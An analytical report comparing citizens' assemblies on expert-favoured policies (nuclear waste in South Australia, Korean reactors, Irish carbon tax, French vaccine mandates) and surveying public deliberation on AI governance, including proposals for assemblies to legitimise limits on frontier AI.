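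A referendum would have been a much better test of consent. The surveys suggest that most measures would have passed, but respondents hadn't yet heard a campaign about the cost of renovating their homes or replacing their cars. Ireland's care amendment also led in the polls before it lost. Some French voters would probably have used the referendum to vote against Macron, as the members feared. The members avoided that risk, but they also gave up the chance to show ministers that they had public support.

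## Whether informed citizens back the policies experts favour

An assembly can help a government pass an expert-favoured policy only if its members endorse the policy. The French convention dropped the carbon tax before studying it properly, so its decision is poor evidence of how citizens judge expert advice after hearing it. Better evidence comes from four other mini-publics, which considered whether to import nuclear waste, finish two nuclear reactors, tax carbon and make childhood vaccines compulsory.

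### South Australia turns down a waste store

In May 2016 a royal commission, a type of official inquiry, supported a plan for South Australia to earn money by storing other countries' nuclear waste. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, which opposes the plan, says it covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste. The article accuses the commission of a strong pro-nuclear bias, but concedes that the commission rejected other proposals as uneconomic.

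The state government then consulted the public in three stages. A jury of 50 citizens chose the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss, and officials held more than 200 information sessions around the state. A second jury of about 350 then met for six days over three weekends. It heard from more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety experts and Aboriginal representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. The government asked the jurors under what circumstances, "if any", the state could pursue the plan.

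Two thirds of the jurors in South Australia's citizens' jury opposed storing nuclear waste "under any circumstances". The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists their concerns as the economics of the plan, safety, trust and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) adds that the jurors had little faith in the royal commission's concept.

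The opposition leader declared the plan dead within about a week of the verdict. Jay Weatherill, the state premier, said at first that the debate wasn't over. He then raised the idea of a referendum, but a Green politician pointed out that the government lacked the votes in the upper house to hold one. According to an article reposted on Indymedia linksunten, an activist site, Weatherill also declared the plan dead in 2017.

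It is unclear how far studying the plan turned jurors against it. Opponents of the plan reported surveys in which public support stayed at 48–49% despite a government publicity campaign. If those figures are right, the jury was much more hostile than the public, but this may partly reflect who volunteered. If half the public opposed the plan and opponents were twice as likely as everyone else to volunteer, two thirds of the volunteers would have been opponents before they heard any witnesses.

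World Nuclear News, which the nuclear industry's trade association runs, similarly complained in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that the selection favoured people who opted in. That is true of almost every assembly. The direction of the skew may be unusual here, since assemblies often attract people who trust the government. Only a comparison of the jurors' views on the first and last days could show how much their conclusions reflected what they learned rather than what they already believed.

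### South Korea finishes two reactors

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidency in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which the nuclear regulator had approved the year before. By the time work stopped, builders had completed 29.5% of the project and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International. Moon's government set up a commission to ask a panel of citizens whether to cancel the reactors, and promised to respect the result. The company building them expected the three-month pause to cost it another 100 billion won, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

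The commission used a deliberative poll and balanced the panel by opinion on the reactors as well as by age and sex, which guards against the skew that may have affected the South Australian jury. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, the commission invited 500 people, of whom 478 came to the orientation day and 471 completed the process. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook with two background chapters by the commission and one chapter each by the main campaigners for and against the reactors.

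At the end of a three-day session in October, 59.5% of the members voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. Jung (2017) notes in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the margin was larger than many people had expected. The commission's chair, Kim Ji-hyung, said that members became increasingly convinced that construction should resume, and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views. Many people had been undecided at first, so support for abandoning the reactors also grew between the first and last of the commission's four surveys, though by less. The final majority therefore came in good part from undecided people taking sides, not mainly from opponents whom the engineers had won over.

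The members also answered a question about nuclear power in general. Power Magazine reports that 53.2% wanted the country to rely on it less, 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. The majority who wanted less nuclear power and the majority who voted to finish the two reactors could consist largely of different people, so the typical member may not have held both views. If everyone who voted to abandon the reactors also wanted less nuclear power, only about 13% of the panel, or some 60 people, wanted both to finish the reactors and to rely less on nuclear power.

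Moon accepted the result. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he thanked the commission for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asked those who had supported his pledge to respect its recommendation. Lafont would object to the claim that the commission chose "on behalf of" the people. Moon kept his wider policy of phasing out nuclear power, which did not contradict the panel.

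Moon dropped his campaign promise to cancel the reactors after 471 citizens disagreed with it, which counts against the sceptics' view that governments adopt only what they already wanted. However, cancelling the reactors would have meant writing off $1.4 billion, and Moon may have welcomed a respectable reason to break his promise. If so, the citizens gave him political cover, and this is a better example of it than Ireland's referendums because no public vote followed. In 2022 South Koreans narrowly elected a president who had promised to reverse the nuclear phase-out, though that election was also about many other issues.

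### Ireland's members agree to pay more

In autumn 2017, the Irish assembly that had dealt with abortion took up parliament's question of how the state could make Ireland a leader on climate change. The organisers added a second weekend, and the assembly received 1,205 submissions, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *How the State can make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change*. The members voted for 13 recommendations. These included a tax on farm emissions, an end to subsidies for peat, and a powerful independent body to oversee climate policy, as Green News reported in *Citizens' Assembly votes for radical overhaul of Irish climate change policy* (2017).

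A majority also said they were willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, provided the state spent the money on climate measures and spared the poorest households. Stop Climate Chaos (2017), a coalition of campaign groups, considered this one of the most striking results. Most surveys ask whether people support a tax, whereas these members said whether they would pay it themselves, which is closer to consent. But they only said they would pay, and they had attended two weekends of presentations that other taxpayers hadn't.

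Experts had considerable influence on the outcome. The assembly's expert advisory group helped prepare the recommendations, which also drew on feedback from 75 members. The proposal on peat echoed a call that John FitzGerald, the economist who chaired the state's climate advisory council, had made at the final session (Green News, in *Citizens' Assembly report on Climate Change released this morning*). He may have had the better argument, but members who hear a proposal from an eminent adviser in the last session have little time to look for flaws in it.

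*Deepening Public Engagement on Climate Change* (Devaney, Torney and colleagues, 2020) describes the recommendations as significantly more radical than many people had expected. An all-party parliamentary committee examined them, and in May 2019 the lower house declared a climate emergency. That October the government raised the carbon tax from €20 to €26 a tonne, and a law passed in 2020 scheduled annual increases to €100 by 2030. A 2021 climate act tasked the advisory council with proposing five-year limits on emissions, which is much of what the members had wanted their independent body to do.

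The farm tax never became law. Farmers are well organised and would have paid it directly, whereas the carbon tax on fuel is spread over everyone. So the government raised the tax it already collected and left out the one farmers would have fought. This fits the sceptics' account, although few governments had dared to schedule a decade of tax rises, and the assembly may well have made that easier. Voters gave the Green Party its best result ever in 2020 but took away all but one of its seats in 2024, so their later behaviour doesn't settle whether they accepted the policy.

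### Two French juries on compulsory vaccines

In 2016 French law required parents to vaccinate their children against only diphtheria, tetanus and polio. The health authorities recommended other vaccines, including those against measles and meningitis, and many parents took this to mean that those vaccines were optional. In an international survey, 41% of French respondents doubted that vaccines were safe. Marisol Touraine, the health minister, asked an independent committee of 17 people, chaired by the immunologist Alain Fischer, to run a consultation and propose a new policy.

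The committee set up one jury of citizens and one of health professionals who were not vaccine specialists. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reports that recruiters found the jurors by telephone using quotas, and that the juries began with 23 and 18 members respectively. Each jury met for six days, and both answered the same six questions, including under what conditions they considered compulsory vaccination acceptable.

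All 22 remaining members of the citizens' jury signed the consultation's *Avis du jury citoyen* (2016), which called vaccination a major medical advance and a collective duty. They split evenly on whether it should be compulsory. Half wanted to keep compulsion and extend it to more vaccines, because they feared that people would take its removal as a sign that vaccines mattered less, and that forgotten diseases would return. The other half wanted to abolish it, arguing that this would put all vaccines on the same footing and avoid provoking people who resent being forced. The jury agreed unanimously on free vaccines, better training for doctors and the same compensation rules for all vaccines. It also accepted that compulsion, with penalties, could be justified in a pandemic.

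The professionals were more hostile to compulsion than the citizens were. Their *Avis du jury de professionnels* (2016) calls the principle "contre-productif" and proposes dropping the word "obligation" for most childhood vaccines. The law would have to change and the public would need to acquire a "vaccine culture" first, and compulsion would remain for serious epidemics and certain jobs. The professionals had learned that countries without compulsory vaccination, such as Germany and Finland, had coverage at least as high as France's.

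Both juries also heard from critics who blame the aluminium salts in vaccines for a muscle disease. The citizens asked for research into vaccines without these salts, and six of the professionals worried that the salts were harmful. The steering committee replied that the salts had been used for nearly a century, that studies had not established a causal link, and that many vaccines would not work without such an additive. Excluding the critics would have made the process look rigged, but including them made a minority view seem more credible than most specialists think it is. Organisers of an assembly on a technical risk face this problem whenever they invite both sides.

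In its *Rapport sur la vaccination* (2016), the committee acknowledged that the professionals preferred to lift compulsion and that half of the citizens' jury also favoured doing so. It nevertheless advised making the recommended childhood vaccines compulsory for the time being, letting parents opt out on grounds of conviction, and abolishing compulsion once trust had recovered. In support, it cited surveys in which fewer than 80% of young parents said they would probably or certainly vaccinate their children against diphtheria, tetanus and polio if the law no longer required it.

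A new government took office in 2017 and adopted only part of this. A law passed that December raised the number of compulsory vaccines from three to 11 for children born from January 2018. It allowed only medical exemptions and required nurseries and schools to turn away children without the required vaccines. Santé publique France's *Vaccination*, a web page by the national public health agency, describes the consultation as the process that led to the proposal. A member of parliament claimed in a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, that both juries had opposed compulsion. Neither account reflects the even split among the citizens.

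Some experts warned that the law would harden opposition to vaccines. Lévy-Bruhl, Fonteneau and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates*, found no sign of this. Among infants, coverage with a first dose of meningitis C vaccine rose from 39.3% to 75.7%, and hepatitis B coverage rose from about 92% to 98%. Coverage also rose among slightly older children whom the law didn't affect. The share who had a first measles dose by 14 months rose by three percentage points, compared with 0.3 points the year before. The share of people who doubted that vaccines were safe fell from 41% in 2015 to 23.7% in 2018.

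These gains have mostly lasted. According to Santé publique France's *Vaccination des enfants, adolescents et jeunes adultes. Données 2025* (2026), 95.5% of two-year-olds have had their first measles dose, 4.6 points more than in 2018, though second-dose coverage is still below the 95% needed to eliminate the disease. In 2024 more than 80% of adults favoured vaccination.

High coverage alone wouldn't show consent, because parents who refuse can't send their children to nursery. The rise in voluntary vaccination and the fall in distrust are better evidence, but the juries' endorsement can hardly explain them, since neither jury endorsed the policy. The government had also launched an information website and campaigned hard for vaccines, and a measles outbreak may have frightened some parents. Emmanuel Grimprel, a paediatrician quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, partly credits the national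 debate of those years. He may be right, but the French case mainly suggests that a public can come to accept a policy experts favour without an assembly endorsing it.

### Comparing the verdicts

| | South Australia, 2016 | South Korea, 2017 | Ireland, 2017 | France, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Royal commission supported importing waste | Regulator had approved the reactors | Economists and official advisers favoured pricing carbon | Steering committee favoured extending compulsion, with an opt-out |
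| Question | Under what circumstances, if any, to import waste | Finish the reactors or abandon them | How the state could lead on climate change | Six open questions, including when compulsion is acceptable |
| Citizens | About 350 | 471 | 99 | 22, plus 16 health professionals |
| Verdict | Two thirds against in any circumstances | 59.5% for finishing; 53.2% for less nuclear power overall | Majority willing to pay higher carbon taxes | Citizens evenly split; professionals against compulsion as a general rule |
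| Government's action | Dropped the plan | Finished the reactors | Raised the carbon tax; no farm tax | Made 11 vaccines compulsory, with medical exemptions only |
| Later public opinion | No policy to react to | Pro-nuclear president elected in 2022 | Greens gained in 2020 and collapsed in 2024 | Doubts about vaccine safety fell from 41% to 23.7% |

Trust in whoever proposes the policy could explain part of the pattern. Many South Australians thought their government wanted the waste store and was looking for support, and the jurors named trust among their objections. In South Korea the president had campaigned against the reactors, so people had no reason to suspect that the panel was set up to approve them. Irish members were pushing a government that had done little about climate change. Citizens may find it easier to agree with experts when that doesn't also mean agreeing with a minister.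 The French convention's refusal to discuss the carbon tax also fits this explanation.

The number of visible losers predicts the verdicts less well. Aboriginal opposition clearly influenced the South Australian jury. But the Irish members were willing to tax farmers, who are highly visible losers, and only the government backed away. In South Korea both options had losers, since abandoning the reactors would have put construction workers out of work and finishing them left nearby residents with two more reactors.

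Agreement among the experts looks like a more promising explanation. Economists broadly agree on carbon pricing, and the Irish members accepted it. French specialists agree that vaccines work but disagree about whether the law should make them compulsory, as did the citizens' jury. In South Australia, some economists disputed the royal commission's business case. The waste store was also a commercial venture that the state could do without, so calling it expert-favoured slightly overstates its support. The French carbon tax is the obvious counterexample, because economists backed it as they did the Irish one.

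The form of the question made less difference than one might expect. Open questions led to clear rejection in South Australia, willing support in Ireland and an even split in France. The only binary question, in South Korea, produced the answer experts favoured, but construction was already nearly a third complete, and many members may have voted to avoid wasting the money already spent. A second question, about nuclear power in general, did keep that result from being mistaken for enthusiasm for the technology.

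Four cases are too few to show which of these explanations is right. If each of the four factors is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The cases also differ in country, subject, size and length. The South Australian and Korean cases are well known partly because their results surprised people. We can safely conclude only that informed citizens sometimes back expert advice and sometimes don't, and that nobody can yet predict which.

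### Being ready to hear no

A minister who commissions an assembly on the nuclear waste store should therefore decide beforehand what she will do if it says no. Weatherill seems not to have done this. He disliked the jury's verdict but spent months unable to revive his plan, and the jury had given his opponents a better argument than they had before. The Flemish experiment suggests that pressing on would have done still more damage.

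An assembly's approval is evidence of public consent only if the assembly could have said no. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the public would accept the store if it studied the evidence. A fair assembly might approve the store 90% of the time if the public would accept it and 20% of the time if not. Its approval then raises the chance that the public would accept the store from 50% to 82%. If the minister has steered the assembly so that those probabilities are 95% and 85%, its approval raises the chance to only 53%. Members of the public who suspect steering are right to ignore the result, and the minister is the person most likely to be misled by it.

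South Australia could refuse the waste and carry on as before because it belonged to other countries. A country with its own waste has to put it somewhere, so the minister can't give the members the option of refusing it. She could find out the cost of using the proposed site, searching for another and storing the waste on the surface for longer, then ask the members to choose between them. If she would accept only one of those answers, she would do better to take the policy to parliament and defend it herself.

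## Citizen deliberation on AI so far

Ordinary citizens have already deliberated about AI, but mostly at the invitation of universities, patient groups and AI companies, none of which can pass a law. The table lists seven attempts to give people outside the industry a say. Landemore describes the company projects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She advised OpenAI on one of them and campaigns for much larger ones, so she knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

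| Process | Convener | Participants | Question | Output | Who had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | EPFL and the University of Geneva | 40, by lottery | Open: members chose the issues | 20 proposals | Nobody |
| Irish health jury, 2024 | IPPOSI, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry | 24, matched to the population | How health care should use AI | 25 recommendations | Nobody |
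| EU panel on democratic resilience | European Commission | About 150, by lottery | How to strengthen democracy, with AI as one topic | 23 recommendations | The Commission, which said they would inform its work |
| Community Forums, 2022–24 | Meta | Nearly 6,500, then over 1,000 in each of two more | Bullying in virtual reality, then rules for chatbots | Participants' considered opinions | Meta, without being bound |
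| Public principles for a chatbot, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | What principles a model should follow | A set of principles and a test model | Anthropic, without being bound |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | OpenAI | 10 funded teams | How to collect public input | Prototypes | OpenAI, without being bound |
| Edinburgh exchange | University of Edinburgh | 99 stakeholders and members of the public | Scottish and British AI policy | Advice to two governments | Nobody |

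Participants in the Swiss, Irish, European and Meta processes discussed AI with each other and were meant to speak as members of the public. The Americans in Anthropic's project proposed principles and voted on them online. OpenAI paid teams to invent methods. The Edinburgh event was a stakeholder meeting.

### Forty people in Lausanne

The Swiss assembly is the best documented of these. It covered the French-speaking part of the country and met at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the federal statistical office, inviting people to take a survey on AI. Of the 734 who replied, 177 (2.5% of those invited) said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The 40 members were then picked by a weighted lottery intended to match the region's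 population on age, sex, education and political views.

The organisers had surveyed everyone who replied, so they could compare the volunteers with the rest. On a political scale from 0 to 10, 11.2% of respondents placed themselves at 8 or above, but only 6.8% of volunteers did. The lottery partly corrected this gap. Of the 37 members who answered the question, three were on the right, compared with the four needed to match the respondents' share.

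The organisers also knew what each volunteer thought of AI, but they don't list this among the traits they balanced, and their report doesn't compare the members' opinions with those of other respondents. They suspect that some people ignored the survey because the subject was technical and they felt they knew little about it. Anyone who didn't respond had no chance of a seat.

The members met over two weekends in November 2025, about a fifth as many days as the average in the OECD's data. On the first day they heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and talked with two members of the national parliament, one centrist and one Green. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the association CH++. Small groups then proposed issues, and a vote narrowed these to eight clusters.

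On the third day the members cut the eight themes to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Five groups each took a theme and set objectives for it. On the last day they wrote proposals, settled disagreements by vote and watched the final wording being written on a large screen. Nobody had given the members a question, which avoided the risk of a loaded one, but it meant they had four days to cover all of AI, including the time spent deciding what to discuss.

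The organisers count 20 proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. The members wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a certified label for work made by humans. They wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use their work. They also asked for an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a federal task force on cybercrime, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person.

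Many of the proposals would cost money and few specify where it would come from, which fits Gallagher's prediction that assemblies will ask governments to spend more. One proposal is for secure funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. The members may well have come to this by themselves, since 57% of the survey's respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But EPFL hosted the assembly and supplied a speaker on both of the days for hearing experts, so it deserves the same suspicion of steering that a ministry would face if it had done this and the assembly had then recommended increasing its budget.

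### Whether the members took up severe risks

Before the assembly, 63% of the survey's respondents said they were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% who were worried about job losses and 81% who were worried about malicious uses such as hacking.

The survey also asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy from a list of six. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI came third with 21.3% of all choices, just behind ethical guidelines and far ahead of support for workers (9.1%). Data protection received 36.4% of choices, and according to the report, 68% of respondents picked it. By the same ratio, about 40% of respondents must have picked preventing dangerous AI.

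The members reversed that order. They made work one of their five issues but did not include uncontrolled AI. In the preamble to their report, they say that AI may be developing too fast for politics and call for limits on the decisions that AI systems can take on their own, an idea they sum up as "AI, good servant, bad master". But no proposal specifies who should set such limits or which systems they should cover, and none mentions frontier AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or restrictions on training. The cybercrime task force comes closest to addressing a severe risk. The audit body could in principle examine powerful models, although the members meant it to check ethics and good practice.

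One possible reason is that the survey listed "uncontrolled or dangerous AI", while the members had to think of the issue themselves. The published summary of Salathé's first lecture covers the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. If nobody explained how an AI system might escape human control, or what a government could do about it, the members had little to base a proposal on. They may also have judged that Switzerland can do more about retraining than about models that foreign companies build, or they may have found the risk less pressing after hearing about the technology.

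A little evidence supports that last explanation. In an exit survey, 39 members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. But the survey had no comparison group, and an AI research centre hosted the assembly. Although members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker has left out. Members could also think better of AI and still want limits on it. Nobody asked them about restrictions on frontier AI, so the assembly offers hardly any evidence of how informed citizens would judge such restrictions.

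No authority had promised to act on the proposals, which the organisers call a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection.

### A jury on health care and a European panel

The Irish jury had a narrower subject, AI in health care, which IPPOSI brought together 24 people to consider between September and December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jurors wanted a regulator with the power to license AI, monitor it and impose penalties, and a separate commissioner to handle complaints from the public. They also asked for contingency plans to protect patients when an AI system fails. This is a familiar kind of risk policy, in which the harm would fall on patients and an existing department could write the rules.

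The jurors had to send their conclusions to two ministers in an open letter because neither minister had commissioned the jury. A senior official of the national health service sat on the jury's oversight panel and welcomed the report, but that didn't oblige the health service to follow it. IPPOSI's chair urged the government to start work at once on a national strategy. In April 2025 the health department said it had recently begun one. However, in its answer to a question in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, the department credited the governing parties' programme and not the jury (Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). This may be another case of a government doing what it already intended.

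The European panel had the most powerful recipient. About 150 citizens from all 27 member states met three times over three months and delivered their recommendations to one of the European Commission's executive vice-presidents, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience, but this didn't commit it to adopting any of them. AI was only one of many topics, alongside social media, civic education, inequality and crisis preparation, so the panel can't have spent long on it.

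### What companies have asked

AI companies have reached far more people than any of these panels. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online small-group discussions across 32 countries about bullying and harassment in Meta's virtual-reality service. In two later forums on generative AI, participants gave their views on how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data. These forums resemble deliberative polls.

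Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, gathered alternative principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a test model on those principles. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on the company's own principles. She takes this as a sign that public input can improve a model and make it more legitimate. The comparison supports only the first claim, because it measured the model's answers and not the opinions of other Americans. She adds that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

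OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. Landemore thinks the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. But wide reach can also make a customer survey look like public deliberation. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users in a single week how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. They answered individually, without hearing anyone else's objections, and people who refuse to use AI weren't asked.

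The sharpest criticism comes from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. Claudia Chwalisz, who speaks for it, co-wrote the OECD's comparison of 289 deliberative processes. In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that the companies still set the agenda, often keep the key questions off it, and are never bound by the public's input. She also criticises digital-only formats, narrow samples, unclear results and the exclusion of people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can amount to democratic oversight, or only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

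The complaint that the public's role is only advisory is the weakest of these, because governments rarely bind themselves to an assembly either. However, voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. Companies have the advantage that they can carry out a recommendation about their own product without a parliamentary majority, as Anthropic did with its test model.

The agenda is a more serious problem. In the projects that Landemore describes, companies asked how a chatbot should behave, and not whether they should build a more powerful one or who could stop them. A rule on data retention costs a company relatively little. Even if Meta had adopted everything its participants wanted, that would be poor evidence that it would accept an expensive limit on training. (Chwalisz does call the experiments important building blocks.)

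Screening out people who know little about AI is especially harmful in a process meant to represent the public. Under the trusted-proxy theory, people who know little about AI most need to see someone like themselves among the participants.

### Open calls and a stakeholder meeting

Governments have also asked for written comments on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such calls. Australia received 510 submissions (about one for every 50,000 people), the United States 326 (about one for every million) and Colombia 73. Academics sent 57.5% of the Colombian responses, and only one came from someone classed as a private individual. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments had publicised its call widely or responded much to the comments.

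The American call for comments came closer to frontier policy than any process in the table. It concerned powerful models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or alter the model. Individuals sent 74% of the comments, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models. Like most open calls, this one probably attracted people who already followed the subject closely, though their arguments may have been good.

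The Edinburgh event was more structured. Over one day, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public discussed AI policy with help from experts. One of their main recommendations was a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the United Kingdom, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. In support of the proposal, the university cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The survey shows dissatisfaction with the present arrangements, but it does not show that an assembly would resolve it.

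### What the wider public made of it

The published results of these processes are about participants or models. The Swiss organisers surveyed the public before the assembly and its members afterwards, but their report describes no later survey of the public. Meta recorded what its participants thought, and Anthropic tested a model's answers.

The Swiss organisers had a random sample of addresses and 734 people who had already answered questions about AI. They could have tested whether the assembly affected public opinion by writing to these people again, telling a random half about the assembly and asking everyone whether they would accept a particular rule. Even if all 734 had replied, the test could reliably have detected only a difference of about ten percentage points or more, so it might have missed an effect as small as those in the Irish and Flemish experiments. It would still have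 provided the first such evidence from this assembly. For now, anyone who expects an assembly on AI to affect public opinion has to rely on studies of basic income, transport and climate taxes.

### The Irish committee's request

Ireland's joint parliamentary committee on AI has twice asked for a national citizens' assembly. The 85 recommendations it made in December 2025 included an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology" (RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*). The aim was to open AI policy and ethics to public dialogue and democratic input (SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*).

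The committee repeated the call in its second report on 9 June 2026. Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. He cited an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and teenagers' worries about work and online safety (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The committee can't convene an assembly itself. Both houses of parliament have to pass resolutions, as the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, explained in Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). A senator pressing for a delayed assembly on education told the Oireachtas that the government has to decide first. A government can therefore prevent an assembly by doing nothing.

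A week after the second report, Martin answered 20 grouped questions in parliament about the national AI strategy. He said he had proposed a forum where the government, trade unions and employers would examine the effects of AI on work. Neither he nor the deputies who spoke mentioned the assembly (Oireachtas, 2026). The committee's chair used his time to discuss a ban on social media for under-16s. At an AI summit in Dublin that autumn, Martin again spoke of bringing unions and other stakeholders into a forum (LBC's *Government does not 'envisage' public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026)). He did not accept or reject the committee's idea on either occasion.

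His forum may be the better choice for questions about jobs. One deputy told him that Covalen, a contractor for Meta, had made 720 workers redundant, blamed AI for 540 of the losses and refused to meet their union. Those workers are an identifiable group with a union to speak for them, while a citizens' assembly chosen by national lottery would probably include none of them. But a forum of employers and unions has no particular standing to decide how much risk the public should accept of a large cyberattack or of losing control of AI.

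The committee's assembly might not decide that either. Its proposed subject covers all of digital technology, and Geoghegan's reasons concern work and children's safety. MacKenzie and Warren's warning about vague topics applies here, as does the Swiss experience of what members leave out when they can choose any topic.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN has started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a coalition of campaigners wants citizens to have a formal part in it. Their proposed Citizens' Track on AI would connect local community assemblies and a worldwide citizens' deliberation to international talks on AI. Supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is running the track's secretariat for now.

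The campaign launched a white paper around the time of events in Geneva in July 2026. At the end of that month it was still asking for a citizens' track, and sent out recommendations for how the next dialogue could support one. In September it held workshops online and in San Francisco and Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Local meetings would be easier to start than a global lottery, but groups that organise their own assemblies will tend to attract people who already care about AI.

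Even a formal place at the UN would not settle who must respond to an assembly's recommendations. The UN can pass them on to its member states, but it can't make a national parliament regulate a company. Landemore has since proposed a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, independent of companies and national governments, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

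## Whether an assembly could legitimize limits on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government could limit it by requiring safety tests, blocking the release of models that fail them, or stopping companies from training more powerful models. The organisers of the Swiss and Irish deliberations on AI didn't ask members to choose between such limits, but several writers have proposed assemblies that could make that choice.

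### A witness for rivals who don't trust each other

Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, published the most ambitious plan in September 2026. Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway. American companies and officials say China will win if they slow down, and each government fears the other would exploit any restraint.

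Slowing AI development has been compared to the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

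To illustrate how much companies would have to trust each other, suppose slowing down is worth 10 to a company if all its rivals also slow down and nothing otherwise, while racing is worth 4 whatever they do. The company should then slow down if it sees at least a 40% chance that all its rivals will. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 80% sure of each one, because 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41.

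Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need verification and a witness they all find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

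The stag hunt argument assumes that every country prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. If a country expects to gain more by racing while its rival holds back, it will race even if it trusts the rival completely. Landemore and Tang reply that such a lead might ruin the leader too, but this persuades only people who already take the danger seriously. President Trump doesn't seem to be one of them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

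It is also unclear what the members would witness. They can't look inside a model, so they would know only what the evaluators told them about it. It might be useful for them to vouch that the thresholds are fair and the evaluators independent, but a government that distrusts the evaluators would still have to decide whether to trust an assembly that relies on them.

### A consultation, a council and some cheaper options

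A month earlier, Landemore had proposed a worldwide consultation in three tiers. In the first, AI systems would ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want the technology to do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

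The plan builds on *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023), which proposed a global assembly alongside local ones. Landemore would still prefer the slower, in-person version if there were time.

The first tier relies on the companies whose products the constitution would restrict, and leaves out people who don't use chatbots. Landemore concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an investigation by The Economist that found AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and were later corrected. But that correction took generations, and she proposes this fast tier because there may be little time.

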